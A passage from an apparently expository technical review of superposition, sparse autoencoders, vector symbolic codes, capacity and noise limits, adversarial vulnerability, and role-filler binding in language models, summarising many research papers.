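where the sum runs over all the other words and is the interference. In the standard account this sum is noise for the bias and the ReLU to remove. But "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage. If their directions overlap, "December" raises the reading of "Christmas" in just those passages where "Christmas" is likely to be present, and the interference helps.

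The trained network used this effect. The directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. No month's direction was at right angles to the others, yet a linear readout accounted for 98% of the variance in the months. In a more extreme case, the network hardly recovered "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, however, the reading accounted for more than half of the variance, and the other words improved the reading in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". Where similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

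The arrangement also needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features, whereas exploiting shared patterns in the data requires a total of only about *m*. Accordingly, Prieto and colleagues saw clusters of related words when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, a common practice called weight decay that is also used to train language models.

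A random codebook lacks this advantage, because "December" overlaps "Christmas" no more than it overlaps any other word. But its overlaps are small and don't depend on the data. Helpful interference can mislead someone trying to read the state, because a high reading for "Beatles" is largely an inference from the surrounding words, and the state contains little trace of the word itself.

Circles and clusters can also have causes other than superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to work out the compass direction from one American city to another, on data in which no pair of cities appeared together more often than any other. The cities' vectors still contained a map, because the calculation required the coordinates. Keeping only the coordinate directions and replacing the rest of the space with its average lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%. Removing the coordinates instead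 lowered it to 22%.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, distinguish *incidental* interference, where unrelated features share space because they rarely occur together, from *structural* interference, where the features' arrangement carries information. They illustrate structural interference with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. A dictionary of five separate vectors doesn't record this grouping.

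Ivanov and colleagues recover the groups by computing the matrix *WW*ᵀ, which stays the same however the features are ordered. In the example, this matrix stretches the plane by a factor of 3/2 and the line by a factor of 2. The plane and the line are its eigenspaces. Each contains one group of features, and features in different eigenspaces don't interfere. The reciprocals of the factors, 2/3 and 1/2, are the shares of a dimension that each feature gets. Ivanov and colleagues prove that, in the toy models, every feature falls within a single eigenspace once the network has used up its capacity. However, the method requires *W*, which nobody has for the features of a language model.

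### Estimating the codebook

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that estimates the feature directions from a large sample of states. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes how its authors trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. They ran text through the model and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer. For each recorded state *h*, the SAE's encoder computes a list of F numbers, where F is far larger than the number of dimensions:

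*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *h* + *c*ᵢ)

The reading direction *e*ᵢ and the bias *c*ᵢ are learned, and the formula has the same form as the toy model's readout. The SAE's decoder then tries to rebuild the state from the list:

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*_F *d*_F

The vectors *d*ᵢ are the estimated feature directions, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce

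‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the *f*ᵢ to zero, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two parts. Without the length ‖*d*ᵢ‖ in the penalty, training could shrink the penalty by making every *f*ᵢ tiny and every *d*ᵢ long. Another common design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest *f*ᵢ.

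Researchers then label each entry from the text on which it is most active. One entry was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. The three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. In each, an average of fewer than 300 were active per token (a word or piece of a word).

### How the estimate goes wrong

The recovered features leave out part of every state. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the rebuilt states left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Enlarging the dictionary has diminishing returns under this training method. In the largest SAE, 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with about 2% in the smallest.

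An entry may also not match exactly one feature. A broad feature in a small SAE often *splits* into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. A related failure, *absorption*, follows from the penalty on activity. Suppose every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge adds a "bridge" direction and a "Golden Gate" direction to the state, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the other. Using a separate entry for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing midway between them reconstructs their sum with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined entry, and the "bridge" entry stays inactive when the Golden Gate Bridge is mentioned.

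Such failures make editing harder. In the chat models mentioned in the first section, one direction controls refusal. But Prakash and colleagues, as cited by Ivanov and colleagues, had to remove 2,538 entries to control refusal through an SAE in the small model Gemma 2 2B. "Backup" entries became active when the researchers suppressed others.

Two SAEs trained on the same states from different random starting weights can also learn different dictionaries. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, even two encoders using the same dictionary can rebuild the states equally well while activating different entries. In the pentagon, for example, features 1 and 3 together can produce the same state as a weaker feature 2 alone, so someone who knows all five directions still can't tell which occurred. A preference for fewer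 active features would select feature 2 in either case.

Nelson and colleagues trace the instability to three properties of SAEs. Entries can't be negative, so the dictionary often contains both a direction and its near-opposite. Directions that are active together may be too similar to separate. The encoder, a single matrix followed by a cut-off, may be too simple to find the best sparse list. Changing the design to address these problems made the SAEs more stable and more accurate at rebuilding the states.

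*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based only on reconstructing the network's states can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### Tests against random directions

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores mean that an SAE has found the right features.

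The first test used artificial states with known features. These were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real data. Each of the four types of SAE accounted for 71% of the variance, but three types found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all for the most common features. The TopK SAE found 43%. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of the directions, while another type, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200.

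The second test used real states, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, and compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. The first version had a dictionary of random vectors that stayed fixed during training. In the second, training could change the dictionary vectors, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a random encoder that stayed fixed.

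The version with limited movement came close to full training on every measure. One type of SAE accounted for 85% of the variance when fully trained and 79% with limited movement. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model label entries and then predict from each label which texts would activate the entry. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for full training and 0.88 for limited movement. They tested editing by swapping entries between cities, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as its language. The fully trained SAE scored 0.72–0.74 at most settings, and the version with limited movement reached 0.78 at one.

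Training can still change a vector substantially while leaving it near its random starting point. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction learned in training. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.02.

The completely random dictionary is a stricter comparison. It did clearly worse on two measures, accounting for 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57–0.62 on editing. But it matched full training, at 0.70, at detecting a concept such as a text's topic or language from a single entry. Among 73,728 entries, some will track almost any broad concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict against SAEs.

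### Whether there is one right dictionary

These failures leave open whether a trained network has a definite set of features to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that it does. They assume that every state is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary, that one can recover the features from the state, and that every combination of K features occurs in sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe the states with fewer active entries. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active entries on some inputs.

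In their example, a person sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents the single word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree appears without a pavement. The person then has to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is longer than "tree".

Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature and only approximate the states. Peng and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such an SAE still finds genuine features, starting with the most frequent, and that a larger SAE finds more. This would explain why two SAEs can differ without either being arbitrary. It also fits the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs found mainly the common features.

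Peng and colleagues tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 entries reappeared in every larger one. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, while a standard method without sparsity mostly found no shared features. Some broad features that had split in medium-sized SAEs returned in the largest, alongside their narrower versions.

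This is good evidence that the instability of SAEs has been overstated, at least for frequent features, but weaker evidence for a unique dictionary. The proof requires features to occur in every combination, and Levine notes that features in real networks co-occur in ways that violate the usual conditions for such proofs. He lists predicting when an SAE will recover correlated features and when it will merge them as an open problem. Agreement between SAEs also doesn't show that the network computes with the directions they share.

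For some purposes, a unique dictionary isn't necessary. Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, changing the strength of selected entries, including those for deception, sycophancy and bias, changed Claude's output in ways that matched their labels. Someone watching for one concept needs only an entry that is reliably active when the concept is present, even if another training run would have divided the concept differently. Ruling a concept out is harder, because its entry may be inactive even when the concept is present, either because a narrower entry has absorbed the feature or because the feature is in the residue.

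## How many symbols fit, and how much noise they survive

Papers on both kinds of code report a "capacity", but they don't all measure the same thing, and Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that go by this name. For reading a state, three questions matter most: how many codewords or feature directions can exist, how many of them one state can contain before reading fails, and how many new features a network can compute from a state. The answers differ so much that a space with room for billions of directions may hold only a few dozen at a time.

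The number of codewords is rarely a constraint, given the exponential growth described in the first section. A designer can draw nearly 4 billion random vectors of 2,048 signs before we should expect even one pair to overlap by more than 0.2. With 4,096 signs, the figure is about 3.5 billion billion. But these figures only concern pairs, and the small overlaps add up when a state contains many codewords at once.

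### How many items a sum can hold

Let the state **x** be the sum of *k* codewords, each made of D random signs. As in the earlier example with six vectors, a stored codeword's score against **x** is D plus noise, and an absent codeword's score is only noise. Each unrelated codeword in the sum adds noise with variance D, so the variance is (*k* − 1)D for a stored codeword's score and *k*D for an absent one's.

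The reader makes a mistake when an absent codeword outscores a stored one. The difference between the two scores averages D and has variance (2*k* − 1)D, so the gap between them, measured in standard deviations, is

D / √((2*k* − 1)D) = √(D / (2*k* − 1)) ≈ √(D / 2*k*)

With D = 4,096 and 20 items in the sum, the gap is about 10 standard deviations, and the chance that a given absent codeword outscores a given stored one is below 10⁻²⁴. With 200 items, the gap is about 3.2 standard deviations and the chance is about 1 in 1,500. If the codebook contains 3,000 absent codewords, about two of them will outscore a typical stored item. A reader who takes the 200 highest scores as the contents of the state will get about eight wrong.

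Gallant and Okaywe, who derive this gap, use a stricter standard, under which every stored item must outscore every absent one. With N absent codewords there are N*k* pairs that could go wrong, so the chance of a perfect list is roughly

1 − N*k* · T(√(D / (2*k* − 1)))

where T(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed number lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. For 20 items and 1,000 absent codewords, the formula gives 899 entries for a perfect list 98% of the time, and simulations gave 900. For 100 items and 100,000 absent codewords, the figures are 6,927 and 7,000. For 1,000 items and a million absent codewords, a 99% chance takes about 90,000 entries. By the 98% standard, our vector of 4,096 entries can hold about 75 items against 3,000 absent ones.

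Someone who can accept a few mistakes needs far fewer entries. In the same simulations, 350 entries were enough to get 18 of the 20 items right, and 2,500 were enough for 90 of the 100.

The required vector length grows in proportion to the number of items in the sum, but only with the logarithm of the codebook size. Adding symbols to the vocabulary therefore takes much less extra length than adding items to a state. Schlegel and colleagues found the same pattern when they fixed the sum at ten items and enlarged the codebook. In every code they tested, the largest codebook a vector could support grew exponentially with the vector's length.

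The derivation assumes unrelated codewords. If the designer gives similar symbols similar vectors, as Gallant and Okaywe recommend for learning, storing "smart" also raises the score of "intelligent", even when "intelligent" is absent. They accept this side effect because it comes from the similarity the designer wanted. Knowing which items tend to occur together can help the reader choose between candidates with close scores.

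### What binding and rounding cost

A bound pair looks like another random vector, so a sum of 15 pairs should be about as noisy as a sum of 15 single items. Schlegel and colleagues tested this with a codebook of 1,000 vectors. They first measured how many entries each code needed to recover 15 bundled items with 99% accuracy, then bundled 15 pairs and recovered all 30 members by unbinding.

| Code | Entries for 15 items | Entries for 15 pairs |
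|---|---|---|
| Fourier HRR | 330 | 340 |
| Multiply-add-permute, sums left as whole numbers | 470 | 490 |
| Holographic reduced (HRR) | 510 | 520 |
| Vector-derived binding | 510 | 550 |
| Matrix binding (MBAT) | 510 | 570 |
| Binary spatter code | 750 | 750 |
| Multiply-add-permute, sums rounded to signs | 790 | 780 |
| Sparse, segment shifting | 320 | 410 |
| Sparse, whole-vector shifting | 320 | 570 |

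Binding barely increases the number of entries that most of these codes need. The sparse codes are the main exception, possibly because merging vectors that are mostly 0s leaves the result with too many 1s. The table counts entries rather than memory. The binary spatter code needs 750 entries and the Fourier HRR needs only 330, but each entry is a single bit in the binary code and an angle in the Fourier HRR. Even at three bits per angle, the Fourier HRR would take up more memory.

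Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove capacity bounds for some of these codes. For the multiply-add-permute code with rounded sums, a length of order *k* log N is enough to test whether a symbol is in a bundle of *k* items, where N is now the size of the whole vocabulary. The same order is enough for bundles of pairs if each role has only one filler. For a sequence of L sets, in which shifting the entries marks each set's position, their guarantee requires about L times that length.

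The proofs for pairs are harder because pairs with a shared member are not independent. If a state contains **a** ⊙ **b**, **b** ⊙ **c** and **a** ⊙ **c**, the third vector is the product of the first two. Clarkson and colleagues still prove guarantees for bundles of such products, but the required vector length rises steeply with the number of vectors in each product.

Rounding increases the number of entries needed more than binding does. When the designer rounds a sum of many vectors to signs, the gap shrinks from √(D / 2*k*) to about √(D / π*k*). Restoring the gap takes π/2, or about 1.57, times as many entries. Schlegel and colleagues measured similar ratios. The rounded version of the multiply-add-permute code needed 1.68 times as many entries as the unrounded one for single items, and 1.59 times as many for pairs.

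Rounding after every addition is much worse than rounding once at the end. Clarkson and colleagues prove that the first item's signal halves each time the designer adds another item. In a vector of 4,096 signs, six more items reduce the first item's score to 64, the typical size of the noise. If the designer adds all seven items first and rounds once, each scores about 1,280.

### What a trained network needs depends on the decoder

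The decoder for a designed code usually takes dot products with the codebook. For a trained network, the decoder could be a researcher's probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the network's own next layer, and some decoders can recover features that others can't.

For the two-feature state *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂ from the previous section, Shi and colleagues calculate that no linear readout can account for more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU accounts for 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance, where *p* is the probability that a feature is present. At *p* = 0.01, that is 99%. So a linear probe can do badly on a feature that a nonlinear readout can recover almost perfectly from the same state.

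Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, analyse the general case, in which *n* possible features take values between −1 and 1 and at most *k* are active at once. The reader uses one fixed linear map with a probe vector for each feature, and every reading must be within ε of the true value for every possible combination of active features. Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order *k*² log *n* is enough and one of order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*) is necessary. The required width therefore grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

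The square comes from bounding the worst case. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/*k*, then *k* active features can't add up to an error of more than ε, even if all their errors have the same sign. Overlaps between random directions shrink as 1/√D, so making them *k* times smaller takes *k*² times the width.

Interference is much larger in the worst case than in the typical one. With 3,000 random codewords of 4,096 entries each, storing 20 picked at random typically shifts the score of an absent target by about 290, up or down. Storing the 20 that overlap most with the target instead raises its score to about 3,580, nearly as high as the stored items at around 4,096.

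Choosing better probes doesn't remove the square. A feature's probe need not point along the feature's own direction, but it should be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the "cat" probe is perpendicular to the "happy" direction and the "happy" probe to the "cat" direction, so both readings are exact. When there are many more features than dimensions, not every feature can have such a probe. Garg and colleagues show that any large set of features must then contain a pair in which one feature disturbs the other's probe. Many features must therefore disturb the same probe, and at least half of them push its reading the same way. Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU helps with the two-feature state, but they prove that in general it does not significantly increase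 the number of features that fit.

Sparse optimisation avoids the square by decoding all the features together. Among the lists of feature values that would produce the state, it finds the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Given suitable directions, this recovers every combination of *k* features exactly at a width of order *k* log(*n*/*k*). *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) proves that no code that stores features as a weighted sum of directions can improve on this order, even with random directions and some chance of failure. However, the decoder needs the whole codebook and has to solve a new optimisation problem for every state.

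This seems to leave designed codes in an odd position, since their readers use plain dot products and yet Gallant and Okaywe found that the length grows only in proportion to *k*. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, resolves the conflict. The quadratic cost is the price of a guarantee that covers every combination of features at once. For any one combination, chosen without looking at the directions, random directions and a single linear map succeed with probability at least 1 − δ if

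D ≥ (2*k* / ε²) · ln(2*n* / δ)

when there is no outside noise. With 20 active features out of 3,000, a tolerance of one half and a 2% chance of failure, this gives about 2,000 dimensions. To protect every possible set of 20 by keeping all the pairwise overlaps below ε/*k*, random directions would need about 64,000. Vompa's bound is cautious, and the formula of Gallant and Okaywe gives roughly half as many dimensions for the same case.

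| Decoder | Which combinations it covers | Width grows as |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | All of them, within a set error | *k*² log *n*, nearly |
| One linear map, random directions | Any one, with high probability | *k* log *n* |
| Sparse optimisation | All of them, exactly | *k* log(*n*/*k*) |

The middle row describes most uses of a designed code, and it may also describe a trained network on typical inputs. But training makes related features share directions rather than choosing directions at random. This helps when those features occur together, as they usually do, but Vompa points out that it doesn't help with an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July".

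The encoder of a standard SAE is a linear map followed by a simple cut-off, so by the result of Garg and colleagues it can read little more than a linear map can. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, which have many layers, can carry out sparse decoding in repeated steps. A language model could therefore store features too densely for a standard SAE to read. Vompa's own SAE makes a first estimate of the features, then corrects it several times by comparing the rebuilt state with the original. In language models, where a few features are much stronger than the rest, the best correction method was to find the strongest feature, subtract it and repeat. The choice of method mattered less in vision models, whose feature strengths are more even.

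### Computing takes more room than storing

A network must also compute with the features it stores, such as by detecting that a text is both in French and about law. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that this takes far more neurons than storing the results. In the paper's main task, a network receives a set of on-off features, only a few of which are on, and computes *m* new features. Each new feature is the AND of two inputs, so it is on only when both are on. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

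The limit comes from counting the possible orderings of *m* ANDs. There are *m*! of them, so if one network design can compute any ordering given the right weights, those weights must hold at least log₂(*m*!) bits, which is close to *m* log₂ *m*. A layer that connects D neurons to D others has D² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, *m* can't grow faster than D²/log D.

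For example, a single layer with 4,096 neurons and one bit per weight could compute at most about 900,000 ANDs, even though 4,096 dimensions have room for billions of billions of nearly perpendicular directions.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, using about √*m* · log *m* neurons. Most of its inputs affect only a few outputs, and the network routes each of these inputs to channels assigned to the outputs it affects. The channels share neurons. The results are exact, so errors do not build up when one such network feeds another.

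The limit applies to a design that must handle every ordering. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network built for one fixed task can be smaller. They describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes the AND of every pair of inputs available at once. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and fires if at least two of them are on. To read the AND of two inputs, one averages the neurons connected to both. When each input arrives on its own line, the number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. But for a million inputs that eighth power is 25 billion, so we can learn little from the result about networks of practical size.

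It is less clear how often training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues review a series of studies in which a small network had to apply the ReLU function to 100 separate features using only 50 neurons. In the first study, the network's error was lower than it would have been if the network had computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and the researchers concluded that it was computing in superposition. A later study traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in the task, and the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. In a third study, a network trained on the task without mixing, using the usual squared error, handled half the features and ignored the others. When the researchers instead raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, the network learned a shared code in which each feature used five to seven neurons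 and each neuron handled ten to twelve features.

A designed code can do some computation without weights, because binding applies the same rule to every pair of symbols. But facts about particular symbols, such as which pairs should trigger an alarm, still have to be stored, and the counting argument applies to them too.

### Random errors

Besides the noise from other items in the same state, errors can come from outside, such as from a faulty memory chip that flips some of the signs. Suppose each entry of **x** has a 10% chance of changing sign. On average, 90% of the entries still count towards a stored item's score and 10% count against it, so the signal falls to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of its former value. In our example with D = 4,096, a stored item now scores about 3,277 instead of 4,096. An absent codeword's score is as noisy as before.

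The same damage is more serious when the state holds more items. With 20 items, the gap falls from about 10 standard deviations to 8, and the reader will notice no difference. With 200 items, it falls from 3.2 to 2.6, and the number of absent codewords that outscore a typical stored item rises from 2 to about 16.

To restore the original gap, the designer must store fewer items or use longer vectors. If a fraction *p* of the signs flip, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, and the number of items that fit is multiplied by (1 − 2*p*)². The table shows how many items a vector of 4,096 entries can hold if about two of 3,000 absent codewords are allowed to outscore a typical stored one.

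| Signs flipped | Items that fit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 5% | 162 |
| 10% | 128 |
| 20% | 72 |
| 30% | 32 |
| 40% | 8 |

Keeping all 200 items at a 10% error rate would take 6,400 entries. Missing entries do less damage than flipped ones, because they remove evidence for the right answer without adding evidence against it. Losing 10% of the entries has the same effect as using a vector that is 10% shorter.

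Random noise added to the entries also reduces capacity. If the noise in each entry has variance σ², it disturbs the scores as much as σ² extra items would. Vompa finds the same tradeoff for features in superposition, where interference and outside noise both count toward one limit on total error, so a state with a lot of interference can tolerate little outside noise.

The noise tolerance of designed codes comes from using many more entries than the information requires. Suppose that we store 20 items out of about 3,000 in a vector of 4,096 signs. An ordinary list could hold the same items as 20 index numbers of 12 bits each, or 240 bits in all, which is one-seventeenth of the space. But if 10% of the bits flip, only about 28% of the index numbers survive, and each damaged one points to an unrelated item or to nothing. The vector, with its sum rounded to signs and the same 10% of them flipped,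 still has a gap of more than six standard deviations, so the reader almost certainly recovers all 20 items. (One could also protect the list with an error-correcting code, which would add bits to it too.)

Schlegel and colleagues describe this trade-off as a deliberate choice. Computers store numbers as compactly as possible and assume exact processing, whereas VSAs spread each symbol over many more entries than they need to tell the symbols apart. Schlegel and colleagues hope this redundancy will let VSAs run on very low-power hardware that makes occasional bit errors.

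One of their tests shows roughly how much rounding real data can tolerate. A robot had to recognise places from pictures taken at different times of day or in different seasons. An image network turned each picture into a vector of 4,096 real numbers. Replacing every number with its sign lowered the recognition score by about 2% on average. Converting the vectors to a sparse binary code lowered it by about 22%, with large differences between data sets, even though the sparse vectors were twice as long.

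### Chosen errors

A code that tolerates random errors can still be vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the errors. Schlegel and colleagues also tested a classifier that identifies which of 21 languages a text is in. It assigns a random vector to each letter, binds the vectors for every three-letter sequence, and adds up the results to get one vector for the text. It makes a vector for each language in the same way from sample texts, then chooses the language whose vector is most similar to the text's.

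Suppose such a vector has 10,000 signs, and a text matches the English vector in 6,500 places and the Dutch vector in 6,250. Its scores are 3,000 for English and 2,500 for Dutch, a margin of 500. If 10% of the text's signs flip at random, both scores shrink and the margin falls to about 400 on average. If the two language vectors differ in 4,000 places, the margin typically varies by about 76 from this average, so the classifier will almost certainly still choose English.

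Good results with random bit errors don't show that the answer would survive an attack. An attacker would flip only signs that match English and not Dutch. Each flip takes 2 from the English score and adds 2 to the Dutch score, so 126 flips, or just over 1% of the signs, are enough to change the answer. In practice, an attacker is more likely to control the text than the vector, and may not find wording that flips the right signs.

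An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a trained network err. For example, changes too small for a person to see can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Superposition may explain why such small changes work. An attacker who wants to raise the reading of one feature can slightly raise many others that overlap with it, and the interference adds up even though each change is too small to matter alone.

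The effect grows with the number of features per dimension. Suppose a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, along directions of length 1. A bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that the squares of a feature's overlaps with the other 99 add up to at least 4 on average. If they add up to 4 for the target feature, a change of total size *r*, spread over the other features in proportion to their overlaps with the target, shifts the target's reading by 2*r*, before any bias or ReLU reduces it. A random change of the same size typically shifts the reading by only about 0.2*r*. In a codebook of 3,000 random vectors with 4,096 entries each, the squares add up to only about 0.73, although bound pairs add more directions. Much of the robustness of designed codes comes from having few vectors per dimension.

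Elhage and colleagues found that as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and that this vulnerability correlated closely with the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to apply this to real networks because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects vulnerability to adversarial attacks and whether the reverse is also true. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often the features were present. The attacks changed each input by 10% of the average input's length. In general, more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, but vulnerability dropped when the features formed opposite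 pairs. So the arrangement of the directions seems to matter, as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. These networks were harder to attack and stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one. But many of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so superposition doesn't explain all of the improvement.

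The evidence from a real network is weaker. Nobody can directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could only test whether robustness affects superposition. They used versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Since nobody can count the features in such a network, they trained SAEs on its states and measured how well the SAEs could rebuild them. With the same number of active entries, SAEs rebuilt the states of more robust networks better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training might concentrate the states along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to rebuild.

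*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial vulnerability, using standard gradient-based attacks on toy models and public data sets. Together, these studies are good evidence that superposition can cause such vulnerability, but we do not yet know how much of the vulnerability of large networks it explains.

If superposition is a major cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples, trained networks face the same trade-off as designed codes: storing more features leaves them less tolerant of noise. Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Gorton and Lewis suggest this happens because the network becomes robust by giving up some of the features it could otherwise have stored.

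## Evidence that trained networks already bind roles to fillers

Language models treat "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" differently, so their states must record who chases whom. A plain sum of feature directions can't do this. If networks learn to do it roughly as designers do, by binding each word to a role, a reader could use the designers' methods to unbind the subject of a sentence, just as they would unbind the tens digit of 842.

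### Replacing a state with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this idea by imitating networks' states with a tensor product representation (TPR), the code that binds by outer product. They first decide which fillers and roles each input contains. They then fit the formula

*h* ≈ *W*(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + *b*

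to a large sample of states. Fitting adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix *W* and the constant *b*, while the network itself stays as it was. *W* turns the TPR's grid of numbers into a vector as long as the state. Finally, they put the formula's output in place of the network's own state and let the rest of the network run. The score is the share of new inputs for which the network still gives a completely correct answer.

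In McCoy and colleagues' simplest case, a network reverses lists of up to six letters. The network's encoder compresses a list such as Q M Z into a single vector, and its decoder turns that vector into Z M Q. The letters are the fillers, and a letter's role could be its position counted from the left, its position counted from the right, both positions together, or the pair of letters on either side of it. As a control, they also gave every letter the same role, which records the letters but not their order.

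The tests covered all five schemes on four types of network, including recurrent networks and transformers, and three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving lists. When the role consisted of both counts, the average score was above 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 0.973 for the other. The control did badly on all twelve, and did well only on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

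Having enough adjustable numbers to fit almost anything doesn't explain the formula's scores. The scheme based on neighbouring letters had 729 roles to adjust and did worse than the two counts, which had 21. The formula also imposes strict rules that a network could break and still solve the task. For example, if places are counted from the left, the state for Q M Z, minus the state for Q S, plus the state for V S, must equal the state for V M Z.

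### Full stops in seven language models

A language model has a state for every token at every layer, so no single vector obviously stands for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the state at the full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to rebuild the sentence word for word from that state. Then they fitted the formula to the full-stop states and gave its output to the same decoder.

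The seven models included GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, both with the real states and with those produced by the formula. For lists of three to five nouns, it typically rebuilt more than 85% exactly from the real states and did about as well with the formula's. It typically rebuilt more than half of the sentences in the hardest set, which were longer and had varied grammar. For these sentences, roles based on word order fitted better than roles based on grammar.

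On these longer sentences, the decoder did better with the formula's output than with the real states it was trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it rebuilt 96% of sentences from the formula's output and 71% from the model's real states. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real states follow the formula imperfectly, and that the formula removes the noise. But the formula is also given the correct words and roles, which someone reading a state doesn't have, so it can clearly encode a word that the real state has blurred or lost. The 71% is therefore the better guide to what the model's own state contains.

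### GPT-OSS with its states replaced

A separate decoder can't show whether the language model itself uses the structure. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues therefore let the model produce the answers. At all 25 layers, they replaced its states for the parts of the input that varied and left its states for the fixed instructions unchanged.

The six tasks came from four domains: arithmetic (such as 7 + −6 × 3), logic (syllogisms), computer code (predicting what a short Python program returns) and language. The language tasks were to make a sentence passive, change its tense or turn it into a question.

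The best-fitting roles were more elaborate than in the small networks. Under this scheme, each token's state holds that token and all the earlier ones, and each role names both the position of the stored word and the position of the token storing it. In "The spy helped the poet", the state at "poet" contains "spy" bound to the role "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". With these roles, the formula almost matched GPT-OSS's own accuracy on every task, with the largest gap, 2.36%, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token stored only itself did worse, so the model's states seem to combine several role-filler pairs.

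### Pairs left out of the fit

A good fit doesn't by itself show that the network binds roles to fillers. If no filler vector is a weighted sum of the others, and the same is true of the role vectors, *W* can map each filler-role pair to any vector. "Cats as subject" and "cats as object" could then get unrelated vectors, as in a dictionary of features with one entry for each combination. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can arrive at such a solution.

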